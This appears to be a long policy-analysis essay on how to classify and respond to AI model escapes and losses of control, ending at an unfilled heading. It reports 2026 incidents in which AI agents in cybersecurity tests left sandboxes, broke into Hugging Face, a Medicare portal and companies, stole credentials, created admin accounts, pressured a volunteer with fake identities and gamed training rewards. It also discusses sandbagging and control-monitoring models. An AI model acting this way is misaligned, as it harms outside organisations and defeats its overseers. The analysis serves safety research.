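Outside review can take up most of the period that a safety case covers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the Google DeepMind case with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months. The case was meant to cover immediate successors to the tested models within four months, so a similar review that began on the day of publication would have finished with only about a month left. The team also points out that developers are constantly trying to improve many of the abilities that a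 safety case assumes a model lacks, so a classification should list the changes that would make it expire.

Classifying models in advance is especially difficult when they can be modified later. Delaney and colleagues note that companies sometimes use internal versions without the usual safety filters, and people outside the company can retrain any model whose weights they have. A "dangerous" classification will usually still hold after such changes, because a model that could cause large-scale harm when its developer tested it probably still can. A "weak" classification is less reliable, since somebody may have added the missing skill. Testers could try retraining a model before they call it weak. They could also adopt Barnett's broader category, which includes models that someone could make dangerous, but it would cover many more models.

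Counting only escapes by capable models also leaves a gap for early versions, which may escape before they are classified. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The January incident that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Delaney and colleagues say that companies typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for about six months. Companies could classify a model before any internal use and test it again as training continues, but some versions would always go untested.

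If a developer notices that someone has stolen a model, the developer's classification gives officials a minimum estimate of what the stolen copy can do. After an unnoticed theft, the copy may turn up later with nothing to connect it to its classification.

When officials can't identify an escaped model, they can still sometimes rule out the most dangerous ones by working out the most capable model the machine could run. An ordinary laptop that is not connected to a hosted model can run only a fairly small one. A server with several of the best processors could run almost any model, because even a leading model needs only a few of them.

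### Deciding when to respond

Officials will often have to act before they know whether a model is dangerous, but this is not an objection to the capability rule as a definition. When a doctor can't tell whether a lump is cancer, the uncertainty is a reason to do a biopsy, and sometimes to operate before the diagnosis is certain, but not to call every lump cancer.

Let *p* be the probability that an escaped model is dangerous, meaning that it is above the chosen level of capability. Let *C* be the cost of a full response that turns out to be needless, such as the cost of taking servers offline and interrupting their owners' businesses. Let *B* be the loss that a response averts if it is needed, after subtracting the cost of the response. A full response has a probability *p* of gaining *B* and a probability 1 − *p* of wasting *C*. It is worthwhile on average if

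*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *C* is $50 million and *B* is $5 billion, the threshold is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. Officials should then respond in full even to a model that is 98% likely to be harmless.

*B* has to allow for the possibility that the response fails. If a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage and the response has a one in ten chance of preventing it, *B* is only about $5 billion. *B* should also leave out any damage that a cheaper measure would have prevented anyway. These illustrative figures show how the threshold depends on the response:

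| Response | Cost if needless (*C*) | Loss averted if needed (*B*) | Respond if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one server and contact the customer | $20,000 | $200 million | 0.01% |
| Take a data centre offline and search for other copies | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
| Cut off a country's internet | $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% |

Officials can therefore almost always take measures that cause little disruption, without deciding whether the model is dangerous. They need much better evidence before they take measures that would do serious harm.

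The value of *p* depends partly on how reliable the earlier tests were. Suppose that 1,000 models escape, that 50 of them are dangerous, and that the tests wrongly classified 5% of the weak models as dangerous. The tests then correctly classified about 903 models as weak. If they also missed 10% of the dangerous models, they classified five of those as weak too. A model classified as weak would then have about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, which is too low for the full response. If the tests missed 30%, the chance would be about 1.6%, and officials should respond in full even though the model was classified as weak.

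The decision changes when the tests miss about 18% of dangerous models. Sandbagging could therefore change the decision just by raising the share they miss from, say, 10% to 20%.

Officials may also be able to investigate first. Suppose two days of work would show for certain whether the model was dangerous, but the delay would lose a tenth of *B*, or $500 million. Waiting costs *p* × $500 million on average and saves (1 − *p*) × $50 million by avoiding needless responses, so it is better to wait if *p* is below about 9%. If *p* is between 1% and 9%, a full response is better than doing nothing, but isolating the server and investigating first is better still. If the model were spreading so fast that a two-day delay would lose half of *B*, waiting would be better only if *p* were below about 2%.

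This reasoning justifies acting as if the model were dangerous, but not calling its escape a catastrophe. Suppose officials face 100 escapes, each with a 2% chance of involving a dangerous model, and can't investigate first. If they respond in full every time, they can expect about 98 needless responses costing $4.9 billion and two needed ones averting $10 billion in losses, so responding every time is the right policy. But if they also called every escape a catastrophe, they would be wrong in about 98 cases by the capability rule's own definition.

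The same is true when the stakes are higher. If *B* were ten times as large, the threshold for a full response would fall to about 0.1%, but each model would still be 98% likely to be harmless. The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, while the label is a claim about what has happened. An analyst estimating the overall risk should likewise use the 2% figure, rather than count the escape as a certain catastrophe just because it was worth responding to.

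A supporter of the every-escape rule might worry that officials won't act urgently enough unless they call an escape a catastrophe. Fire brigades agree in advance which alarms they will answer, and record a fire only if they find one. Governments could similarly agree to respond to any "suspected dangerous escape" above a set probability, before deciding whether it counts as a catastrophe.

Suppose the hosting company finds the student's news summariser on a Friday and cannot identify it. The server has powerful processors, so officials put the probability that the model is dangerous at 3%. They have the server isolated while they investigate. By Sunday they have matched the weights to a small open-weight model and read the scaffold, which only collects headlines. The company switches the summariser off and fixes the billing fault, and nobody has to retract an announcement of a catastrophe.

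## Grading escapes by damage and duration

Officials who follow the damage rule need to know only how much harm an escaped model has done and how long that harm lasts, not what the model could do. Researchers have published several scales that officials could use. The scales mostly match on extreme cases, but they differ on an escape that does little harm and never quite ends.

Suppose a weak model escapes onto poorly secured office computers and runs there for a year. It causes $200,000 of damage, mostly in electricity, cloud bills and cleanup workers' wages. The workers delete copies every week, but some always survive, and nobody expects to remove them all. This escape is a catastrophe under the every-escape rule but not under the capability rule. Under the damage rule, the answer depends on which scale is used.

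### Three degrees, measured in dollars

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research based their three degrees of loss of control on other people's scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, but only 12 had outcomes concrete enough for them to estimate the damage. They classified eight of these as bounded loss of control, four as strict loss of control (all ending in human extinction), and none as deviation, the mildest degree.

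Stix and colleagues scored each scenario from 0 to 100 for severity and for persistence. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it means preventing the AI from doing more damage and halting any harmful process it has already started, but not repairing the damage already done. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again.

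They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, and converted it to a score with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. These are some of their cost estimates, with the scores that the formula gives:

| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit copies of an AI steal from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 |
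| An email assistant makes Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| The United States and China come into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Humanity becomes extinct | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The estimates are rough. The one for biological weapons is the cost of COVID-19, and the one for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000.

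The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, a score of 62. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so they could have justified a much lower boundary. They say none of their boundaries is meant to be exact.

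The weak model's $200,000 of damage scores 36, which makes its escape a deviation. The scale is logarithmic, so although this score is more than halfway to the boundary, the model would have to do 7,000 times as much damage to reach it, which would take 7,000 years at its current rate.

However, the escape doesn't fit the description of a deviation, which people are supposed to be able to stop at little or no cost. The persistence score doesn't show the difference because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both scores. Few of the scenarios described persistence in detail, and the researchers expected the two measures to be nearly equivalent for the 12 they plotted. They cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage. It is reasonable to assume that damage and duration rise together in large disasters, but a problem that does little damage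 can also last a very long time.

An escape by itself counts for little on this scale. In the theft scenario, an AI hacks into other computers to run illicit copies of itself, and the copies steal billions of dollars. Stix and colleagues counted only the stolen money. By the same method, the escape would have cost close to zero if the copies had stolen nothing.

### Warning levels

Intelligence agencies look for early signs of an attack so that they can warn of it in time. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they list seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Their warning levels depend on where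 these signs appear and in what combination:

- Level 0: no signs in research, testing or real use.
- Level 1: signs only in research and controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign.
- Level 3: consistent patterns across different uses, two or more signs in the same system, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated.
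- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms.
- Level 5: a breakdown of control with harm on a large scale, or a system that has pursued its own aims with effects cascading through other systems or infrastructure.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. Up to Level 3, people can still intervene and restore the system to a safe state, but from Level 4 they can do so only by destructive means. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the scale, Verma explains that the step depends on whether the situation is reversible in theory.

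The weak model is operating in the real world, so its escape reaches at least Level 2. It has taken resources without permission, and if it also tries to avoid deletion, those two signs are enough for Level 3. The escape arguably reaches Level 4, because the model has done measurable harm (the scale sets no minimum), it operates outside its intended limits, and nobody can completely reverse its escape.

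A stricter reader would object that the incidents are not widespread. The criteria are joined by "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet. The institute seems to read them strictly, since it placed that summer's incidents at Level 2 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), even though it found three signs together in one incident.

The scale may also be unsuitable for grading a single escape. It is modelled on Britain's terrorism threat levels, which describe how likely an attack is, not how much damage one has done. A single escaped model that is a nuisance nobody can get rid of is fairly weak evidence about the general danger from AI.

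### Costly to reverse or impossible to reverse

Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into those that are extremely costly to reverse and those that are impossible to reverse. In a costly case, people need a plan for containing the AI, eliminating the threat and recovering. In an impossible case no such plan would help, so people have to prepare beforehand, for example by equipping power plants with physical shutdown controls that an AI cannot override. Such preparations could make some of the impossible cases reversible, though still costly.

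Gruetzemacher's idea of containment allows copies of an AI to survive as long as they can't operate freely. People can also start to recover before they have eliminated the AI, although its survival makes recovery harder. The weak model's escape, a $200,000 nuisance, therefore need not be grouped with the permanent marginalisation of humanity as one of the impossible cases, even though nobody can fully remove the model. If companies can confine it to a few neglected machines, they have regained most of the control that matters, much as a city can control its rats without catching all of them.

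Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AIs by their capability and by how deeply they have become entrenched:

- A "nuisance rogue" resists people's control but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain.
- An "ARA swarm" is a scattered population of modestly capable agents that are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere and keep copying themselves.
- A "self-exfiltration window" is the short period after a highly capable system escapes and before it has set up backups.
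- A "rogue AI" is both highly capable and deeply entrenched.

The weak model is a nuisance rogue if it has only a few copies and closer to a swarm if it has thousands. Either way, only the lowest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response makes sense, because shutting down even one region's network would probably cost far more than $200,000.

### When the harm is small but permanent

The same escape therefore gets very different grades:

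| Scale | Grade | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, the lowest degree | The damage is far below $1.4 billion |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Anything from Level 2 to Level 4 | How many of the criteria a case must meet |
| Gruetzemacher | Impossible to reverse, or a minor case that needs only the lowest class of response | Whether regaining control means removing every copy |

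Most of the disagreement is about whether permanence is bad in itself or only because it gives the harm more time to add up. If only the total harm matters, a permanent harm can be given a single dollar value. Economists often value a permanent yearly loss by dividing it by a discount rate, which gives less weight to losses further in the future. At a rate of 4%, losing $200,000 a year forever is equivalent to losing $5 million today. This is 25 times one year's loss, but it scores only 45 on Stix and colleagues' scale. A permanent harm would have to cost $56 million a year to reach their $1.4 billion boundary.

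Permanence can therefore make a moderate harm catastrophic, but it can't make a small harm catastrophic unless that harm grows. It still deserves its own score because it affects how people should respond. They need emergency workers for a brief, severe incident and a modest yearly budget for a small, permanent one.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) treats irreversibility as a separate criterion and assesses it in four stages: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical systems and restoring society to its earlier state. For the weak model, responders can mostly contain the incident but can't fully restore control. Technicians can wipe and restore the affected machines, and society hasn't changed enough to need restoring. Assessing each stage separately is much more informative than calling the whole escape irreversible.

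Grading an escape also doesn't determine how officials should respond. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to the question in AI companies' safety frameworks. Gruetzemacher has since linked classes of response to severity, but concedes that the lines between them are unclear. Stix and colleagues draw a precise boundary, but it separates categories of event, not kinds of response. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the weak model, yet one might file a report while the other called an emergency meeting.

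### Damage that has not happened yet

Even the worst escape may do little damage at first, so a scale based on damage can give it a low grade in the days when action would help most. Suppose ten copies of an escaped model do $3,000 of damage in their first week, and both the number of copies and the weekly damage then double every week. After ten weeks the total damage is about $3.1 million, and the escape still counts as a deviation. The total passes $1.4 billion in the nineteenth week, when there are 2.6 million copies. Growth would probably slow before then, but the escape would still have been much easier to deal with in the first week.

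Early damage is also a poor guide to what will follow. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) notes that a major cyber incident is hard to tell from an everyday one in its early stages. Stix and colleagues accept that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify when it happened. They also accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

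Sometimes nobody can see both the escape and the harm. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer who discovers that a model's weights have leaked is unlikely to see what happens next. If officials wait for confirmed harm, as some laws require, they may hear about the leak too late to intervene.

Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that some events, including leaked weights and a developer's loss of control, should trigger an international response before anyone has confirmed any harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. But that rule covers only particular diseases known to be dangerous, so it is closer to a rule that judges escapes by the model's capabilities than to one that counts every escape.

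They justify early escalation by three conditions: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no one can see the whole path from cause to harm. A weak model's escape doesn't meet the second condition, yet their trigger makes no exception for weak models. Leaving out the exception is defensible if the trigger only starts an exchange of information, because it may take too long to establish that a model is weak, but meeting the trigger doesn't make the escape a catastrophe.

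A supporter of the damage rule can instead grade escapes by expected damage, which is the sum of each possible outcome's damage multiplied by its probability. Suppose two models have each done $3,000 of damage since they escaped. The first, a weak model, has a 99% chance of doing $200,000 of damage in total and a 1% chance of doing $20 million, so its expected damage is about $400,000. The second, a highly capable model, has a 5% chance of doing $50 billion, which alone adds $2.5 billion to its expected damage. Its escape is therefore above Stix and colleagues' boundary from the first day.

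So the objection is strong against scales that count only the damage already done, but much weaker against those that include expected damage. Some existing systems separate actual from potential harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses "incident" and "disaster" for the former and "hazard" for the latter. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they obtained about 1.5 million login tokens. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but the harm could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had got in first. Reporting both numbers is more useful than averaging them.

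Estimating expected damage means judging what the model can do, which the damage rule was supposed to avoid. But an error often matters less than it does under the capability rule. If assessors mistakenly double their estimate of the probability of a disaster, they roughly double the expected damage, whereas a small error near a capability threshold can cause a harmless escape to be classified as a catastrophe. Assessors can also take account of what the model is doing, so a highly capable model that only collects headlines would get a lower estimate than one that is breaking into banks.

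Very unlikely disasters are a more serious problem for the damage rule. At Stix and colleagues' figure of $543.5 trillion for human extinction, an expected loss of $1.4 billion corresponds to a 1 in 390,000 chance of extinction. Anyone who thought the weak model's escape raised the risk of extinction by more than that would have to grade it alongside national disasters. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. A sufficiently pessimistic assessor would therefore get much the same results from the damage rule as from the every-escape rule.

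Once a weak model has been running for some time, it may be more practical to watch for changes in the harm it causes. Gomez and colleagues suggest this for harms that continue at a low level with no clear beginning or end. If the presence of such a harm triggers an alarm, the alarm never stops, but if officials ignore the harm, they may not notice when it gets worse. Financial firms have a similar problem with fraud, so they compare their losses with a normal level and escalate only when the losses exceed a set tolerance.

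The weak model causes $200,000 a year in damage, or about $17,000 a month. Officials might tolerate up to $30,000 a month, and investigate if the damage exceeded that or the number of infected machines doubled. They would then have a good chance of noticing if someone gave the model a better scaffold or it began to spread faster. But they would not notice a model that kept its damage low while it prepared a single large attack. If they suspect a model could do this, they need to estimate its expected damage, however uncertain the estimate is.

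## The escapes of 2026 under each rule

The weak model on the office computers is hypothetical. In the main incidents of 2026, the agents that exceeded their limits ran on some of the most capable models in existence. Most were taking cybersecurity tests with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and they seem to have been trying to finish the test rather than to get away from anyone.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

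In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access. OpenAI reports that the agents got onto the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, apparently to look for the answers to their tests. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

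The Institute for Security and Technology, citing Hugging Face's reconstruction, says the attack involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The successful ones let the agents run code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and take credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets the company offers to the public.

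Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI realised only on July 20 that its agents were probably the intruders, and said so publicly on July 21.

OpenAI describes in some detail what the agents took and doesn't mention model weights, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that none were taken. On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, so outsiders could reasonably ask whether weights had left the company.

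There is no sign that any model kept running after OpenAI stopped the tests, but the agents' access sometimes remained after the agents had stopped. They had left stolen keys and other material in a shared internal system, and on July 19 agents running on a different model found some of it and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. An operator who ends a run may still have to find everything the agent left behind.

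### Anthropic's seven runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six runs. The case from January that Anthropic found later brings the total to four incidents and seven runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. In four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It also deleted some records.
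- Claude Mythos 5 released a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

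Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. So they didn't have to break out of anything, although they went far beyond the exercise. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the first three incidents, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of the four. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

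### Permitted internet access in a British test

In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the agents had permission to use the internet. The boundary they crossed was the scope of their task. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of these runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. (The Institute for Security and Technology gives a total of 17, with 15 by Mythos 5.)

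In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert and found that they had caused no harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

This was the mildest of the incidents in that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. But the behaviour was arguably the most worrying, because the agent deceived real people without being told to.

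### The Medicare portal

The Australian government revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files and dates the breach to June, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates it to July 18, citing Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

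The site held aggregate figures on health spending. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems. It is unclear how long the agent had access, and there is no public sign that it kept running or that weights left OpenAI.

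Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. OpenAI also rated two other cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called misaligned agent activity.

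### No clear catastrophe under any rule

The every-escape rule and the capability rule both require unsanctioned persistent operation, which these incidents mostly lack:

| Incident | Every-escape rule | Capability rule | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Probably not a catastrophe, because OpenAI could end the runs | Same result, although the models were highly capable | Low grade: stolen data and credentials, costly repairs |
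| Anthropic's four incidents | Not a catastrophe, because every run ended | Not a catastrophe, for the same reason | Low grade: several organisations breached, some data taken or deleted |
| UK AISI's test | Not a catastrophe, because UK AISI stopped the runs | Not a catastrophe, for the same reason | Lowest grade: no harm found |
| Medicare portal | Not a catastrophe on the public evidence | Not a catastrophe on the public evidence | Low grade: non-public files accessed |

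The Hugging Face case comes closest to meeting the requirement. The agents' activity went unnoticed for longer than the few days that Anthropic uses as its threshold for a persistent rogue deployment. But OpenAI could readily have stopped the agents even without knowing what they were doing, because it had started them itself and knew they were running. If the agents had started a hidden copy of their model on Hugging Face's servers, and the copy had survived the end of the tests, the case would have met the requirement.

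Even if the intrusion counted as persistent operation, it wouldn't help anyone choose between the every-escape rule and the capability rule, because the capability rule would probably count it too. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws and used them against a company with experienced security staff.

The damage rule gives a low grade partly because its top grades require so much damage. If the response to the Hugging Face intrusion cost the affected companies a combined $10 million, the intrusion would score 47 on Stix and colleagues' scale. The cost would have to be 140 times higher to leave the lowest category. The potential harm was greater, since many people build software with models downloaded from Hugging Face. The agents had changed a private code repository and proposed a further change that never reached the live service.

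Without the persistence requirement, every entry in the first column of the table would count as a catastrophe, and so would many of the cases behind OpenAI's notifications. Governments would have had to announce dozens of AI catastrophes in a single year, including UK AISI's test, which did no known harm.

### The missing weak model

None of these incidents involved a weak model. Even the oldest Claude model involved was an early version of Opus 4.6, and the finished Opus 4.6 was the most successful model in Air and colleagues' replication trials.

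The research on everyday use does not fill the gap. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) examined more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system had schemed or done something related, such as getting round a safeguard or lying to its user. Some caused harm, including the loss of important files, but none was catastrophic. An agent that deletes its user's files against instructions has gone outside its limits, but it normally stops when the user closes the program.

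None of these accounts documents a truly weak model that kept running without permission, but one may have gone unreported. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could find only incidents that somebody had noticed and posted about, and nobody sees a case like the student's news summariser. The AI companies searched the records of their own models, which would not include a small open-weight model on a stranger's server. Security companies might come across one, but they would have little reason to publicise a program that only collected headlines.

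The incidents of 2026 show that capable agents can cross several kinds of boundary without persisting. They provide little evidence about how often weak models persist or what happens when they do, so the dispute about weak models still rests on arguments and laboratory experiments.

### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006 test runs, a rough rate of one in 23,500. At that rate, 10 million runs would produce about 426 affected ones.

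The result depends enormously on which runs are in the sample, as two other counts show:

| Sample | Affected runs | Rate | Implied number in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 426 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million | 0.15 |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 | 2.1 million |

The first sample consists of tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have been able to reach the internet. The second includes many records with little chance of a similar incident, and some are logs of agents that each did part of a larger task, so not all of them are separate runs. The third covers one very difficult challenge. None of these rates is wrong, but each depends on what was sampled as well as on the model.

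The first rate is also less certain than it looks. Four of the six affected runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the model attacked the same company, so they are better treated as one event. That leaves three independent events in 141,006 runs, or about 213 in 10 million. With only three events, chance could easily have made the count much higher or lower, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44 to 620 in 10 million.

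Even a precise rate wouldn't apply to ordinary use. In all of Anthropic's incidents, the model had instructions to break into a computer and lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. It had also been told, and may have believed, that nothing it could reach was real. None of these conditions is present when someone asks Claude to plan a holiday, for example, which is why Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

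OpenAI found that repeating its cybersecurity tests with the instructions and software of its commercial products could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction applied to Anthropic's rate, 10 million runs would produce about four affected runs instead of 426. It might not apply, because the figure comes from another company's models and a different test. People also use commercial agents far more than 10 million times, so even a very low rate could produce many incidents.

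### What a harmless escape is evidence of

The Institute for Security and Technology treated the incidents as evidence about future danger when it rated them at Level 2 in early August. It chose that level mainly because the agents had acted against real systems and had acquired resources without permission in every case, which is a warning sign. Later disclosures might support Level 3, but they came after companies had started searching much harder, so the rise in known cases may not mean that incidents became more common.

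How worrying an escape is depends on why it happened. The institute found that in every incident, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. These are all failures of containment. But an agent also has to exploit these failures to escape, and it may do so because of a faulty instruction or because it tends to ignore limits.

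A weak model's escape would be most informative about containment. If a weak model gets out of a sandbox, a more capable one probably can too. But a weak model's failure to escape does not show that a more capable one would also fail. According to the institute, earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and had given up. They failed because they were less persistent or less able, not because the sandbox was secure.

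OpenAI also had several warnings from escapes that did little harm. In May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On June 27, an automated alert led staff to agents that were misusing an internal service, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents overloaded the service and it stopped working. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its tests on July 7, but agents got back on the internet the next day through a different flaw. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. These events are the best evidence from 2026 for investigating every escape, even a harmless one. OpenAI could have investigated how the agents got online in May without calling those events a catastrophe.

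Faulty instructions also played a part. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and didn't specify which systems they could attack. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to one another. Some of them may be impossible, and an agent that cannot succeed within the rules has more reason to break them.

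Better instructions help but don't seem to solve the problem. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with and without a reminder to stay within the task. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. UK AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly suggested there was no legitimate solution, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

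The remaining possibility is that the incidents reflect a tendency in the models. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from that model's incident, and they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

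Anthropic could separate these causes because it had complete records and could change one detail at a time. An investigator who finds an unknown agent on a rented server usually cannot do this, and may learn only that the containment failed. The news summariser is an extreme case, because its escape is evidence of a billing fault but not of what the model would do if it had a choice.

### Does observed misbehaviour predict loss of control?

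A tendency to break rules matters more if developers' methods pass it on to later models. OpenAI found that some of its agents had learned during training to exploit their surroundings, because doing so sometimes earned a reward. The behaviour became more common as training went on. The agents that revived the message system in July had trained while the first system was in use. A harmless workaround can therefore affect later behaviour without any copy of the model surviving outside the company.

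In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a mathematical model of how this might lead to a loss of control. The model divides the work AI does to build new AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes oversight harder. Each kind tends to produce more of the same kind. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, while monitoring and repair remove some of them.

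A much simpler calculation shows how these forces balance. Suppose that in each generation 5% of cooperative work turns uncooperative by accident, and developers correct 20% of uncooperative work. The uncooperative share settles where the two flows are equal:

uncooperative share = 5% / (5% + 20%) = 20%

The uncooperative share falls to 11% if developers halve the leakage and rises to 50% if the correction rate drops to 5%. EleutherAI's model adds a feedback that raises the share further. In it, people rely on cooperative AI for much of the monitoring, so correction weakens as the uncooperative share grows.

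EleutherAI treats a 10% share of uncooperative work as high risk, and its central estimates put the share at about 25%. The share would stay just below 10% if leakage were half as large, or if monitoring and repair were three to six times as effective. These changes are moderate given how little anyone knows about the true values, so the model's results suggest only that people could lose control, not that they will.

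In most of the simulations, observed misbehaviour rises with actual misbehaviour, even though uncooperative systems hide some of it. Every simulated future that goes well looks almost the same as one that goes badly, but many of the bad futures don't resemble any good one. So a high rate of observed misbehaviour is a real warning, while a low rate is only weakly reassuring, because a company that reports no escapes may have safe models or poor monitoring.

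There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to the incidents of 2026. EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, but accepts that this is not true today. If only a small fraction spreads, the uncooperative share stays small. The model also covers misbehaviour in general, and an agent that attacks the wrong company during a test hasn't necessarily made its successors harder to oversee.

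EleutherAI found support for one of its predictions, that newer tests reveal more misbehaviour in the same model than older ones did. It recommends that developers keep their old tests and models so they can measure how much they originally missed. Anthropic's wider search was a check of this kind, and repeating it with better tools would show whether the first search missed anything.

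## How laws and company policies draw the line

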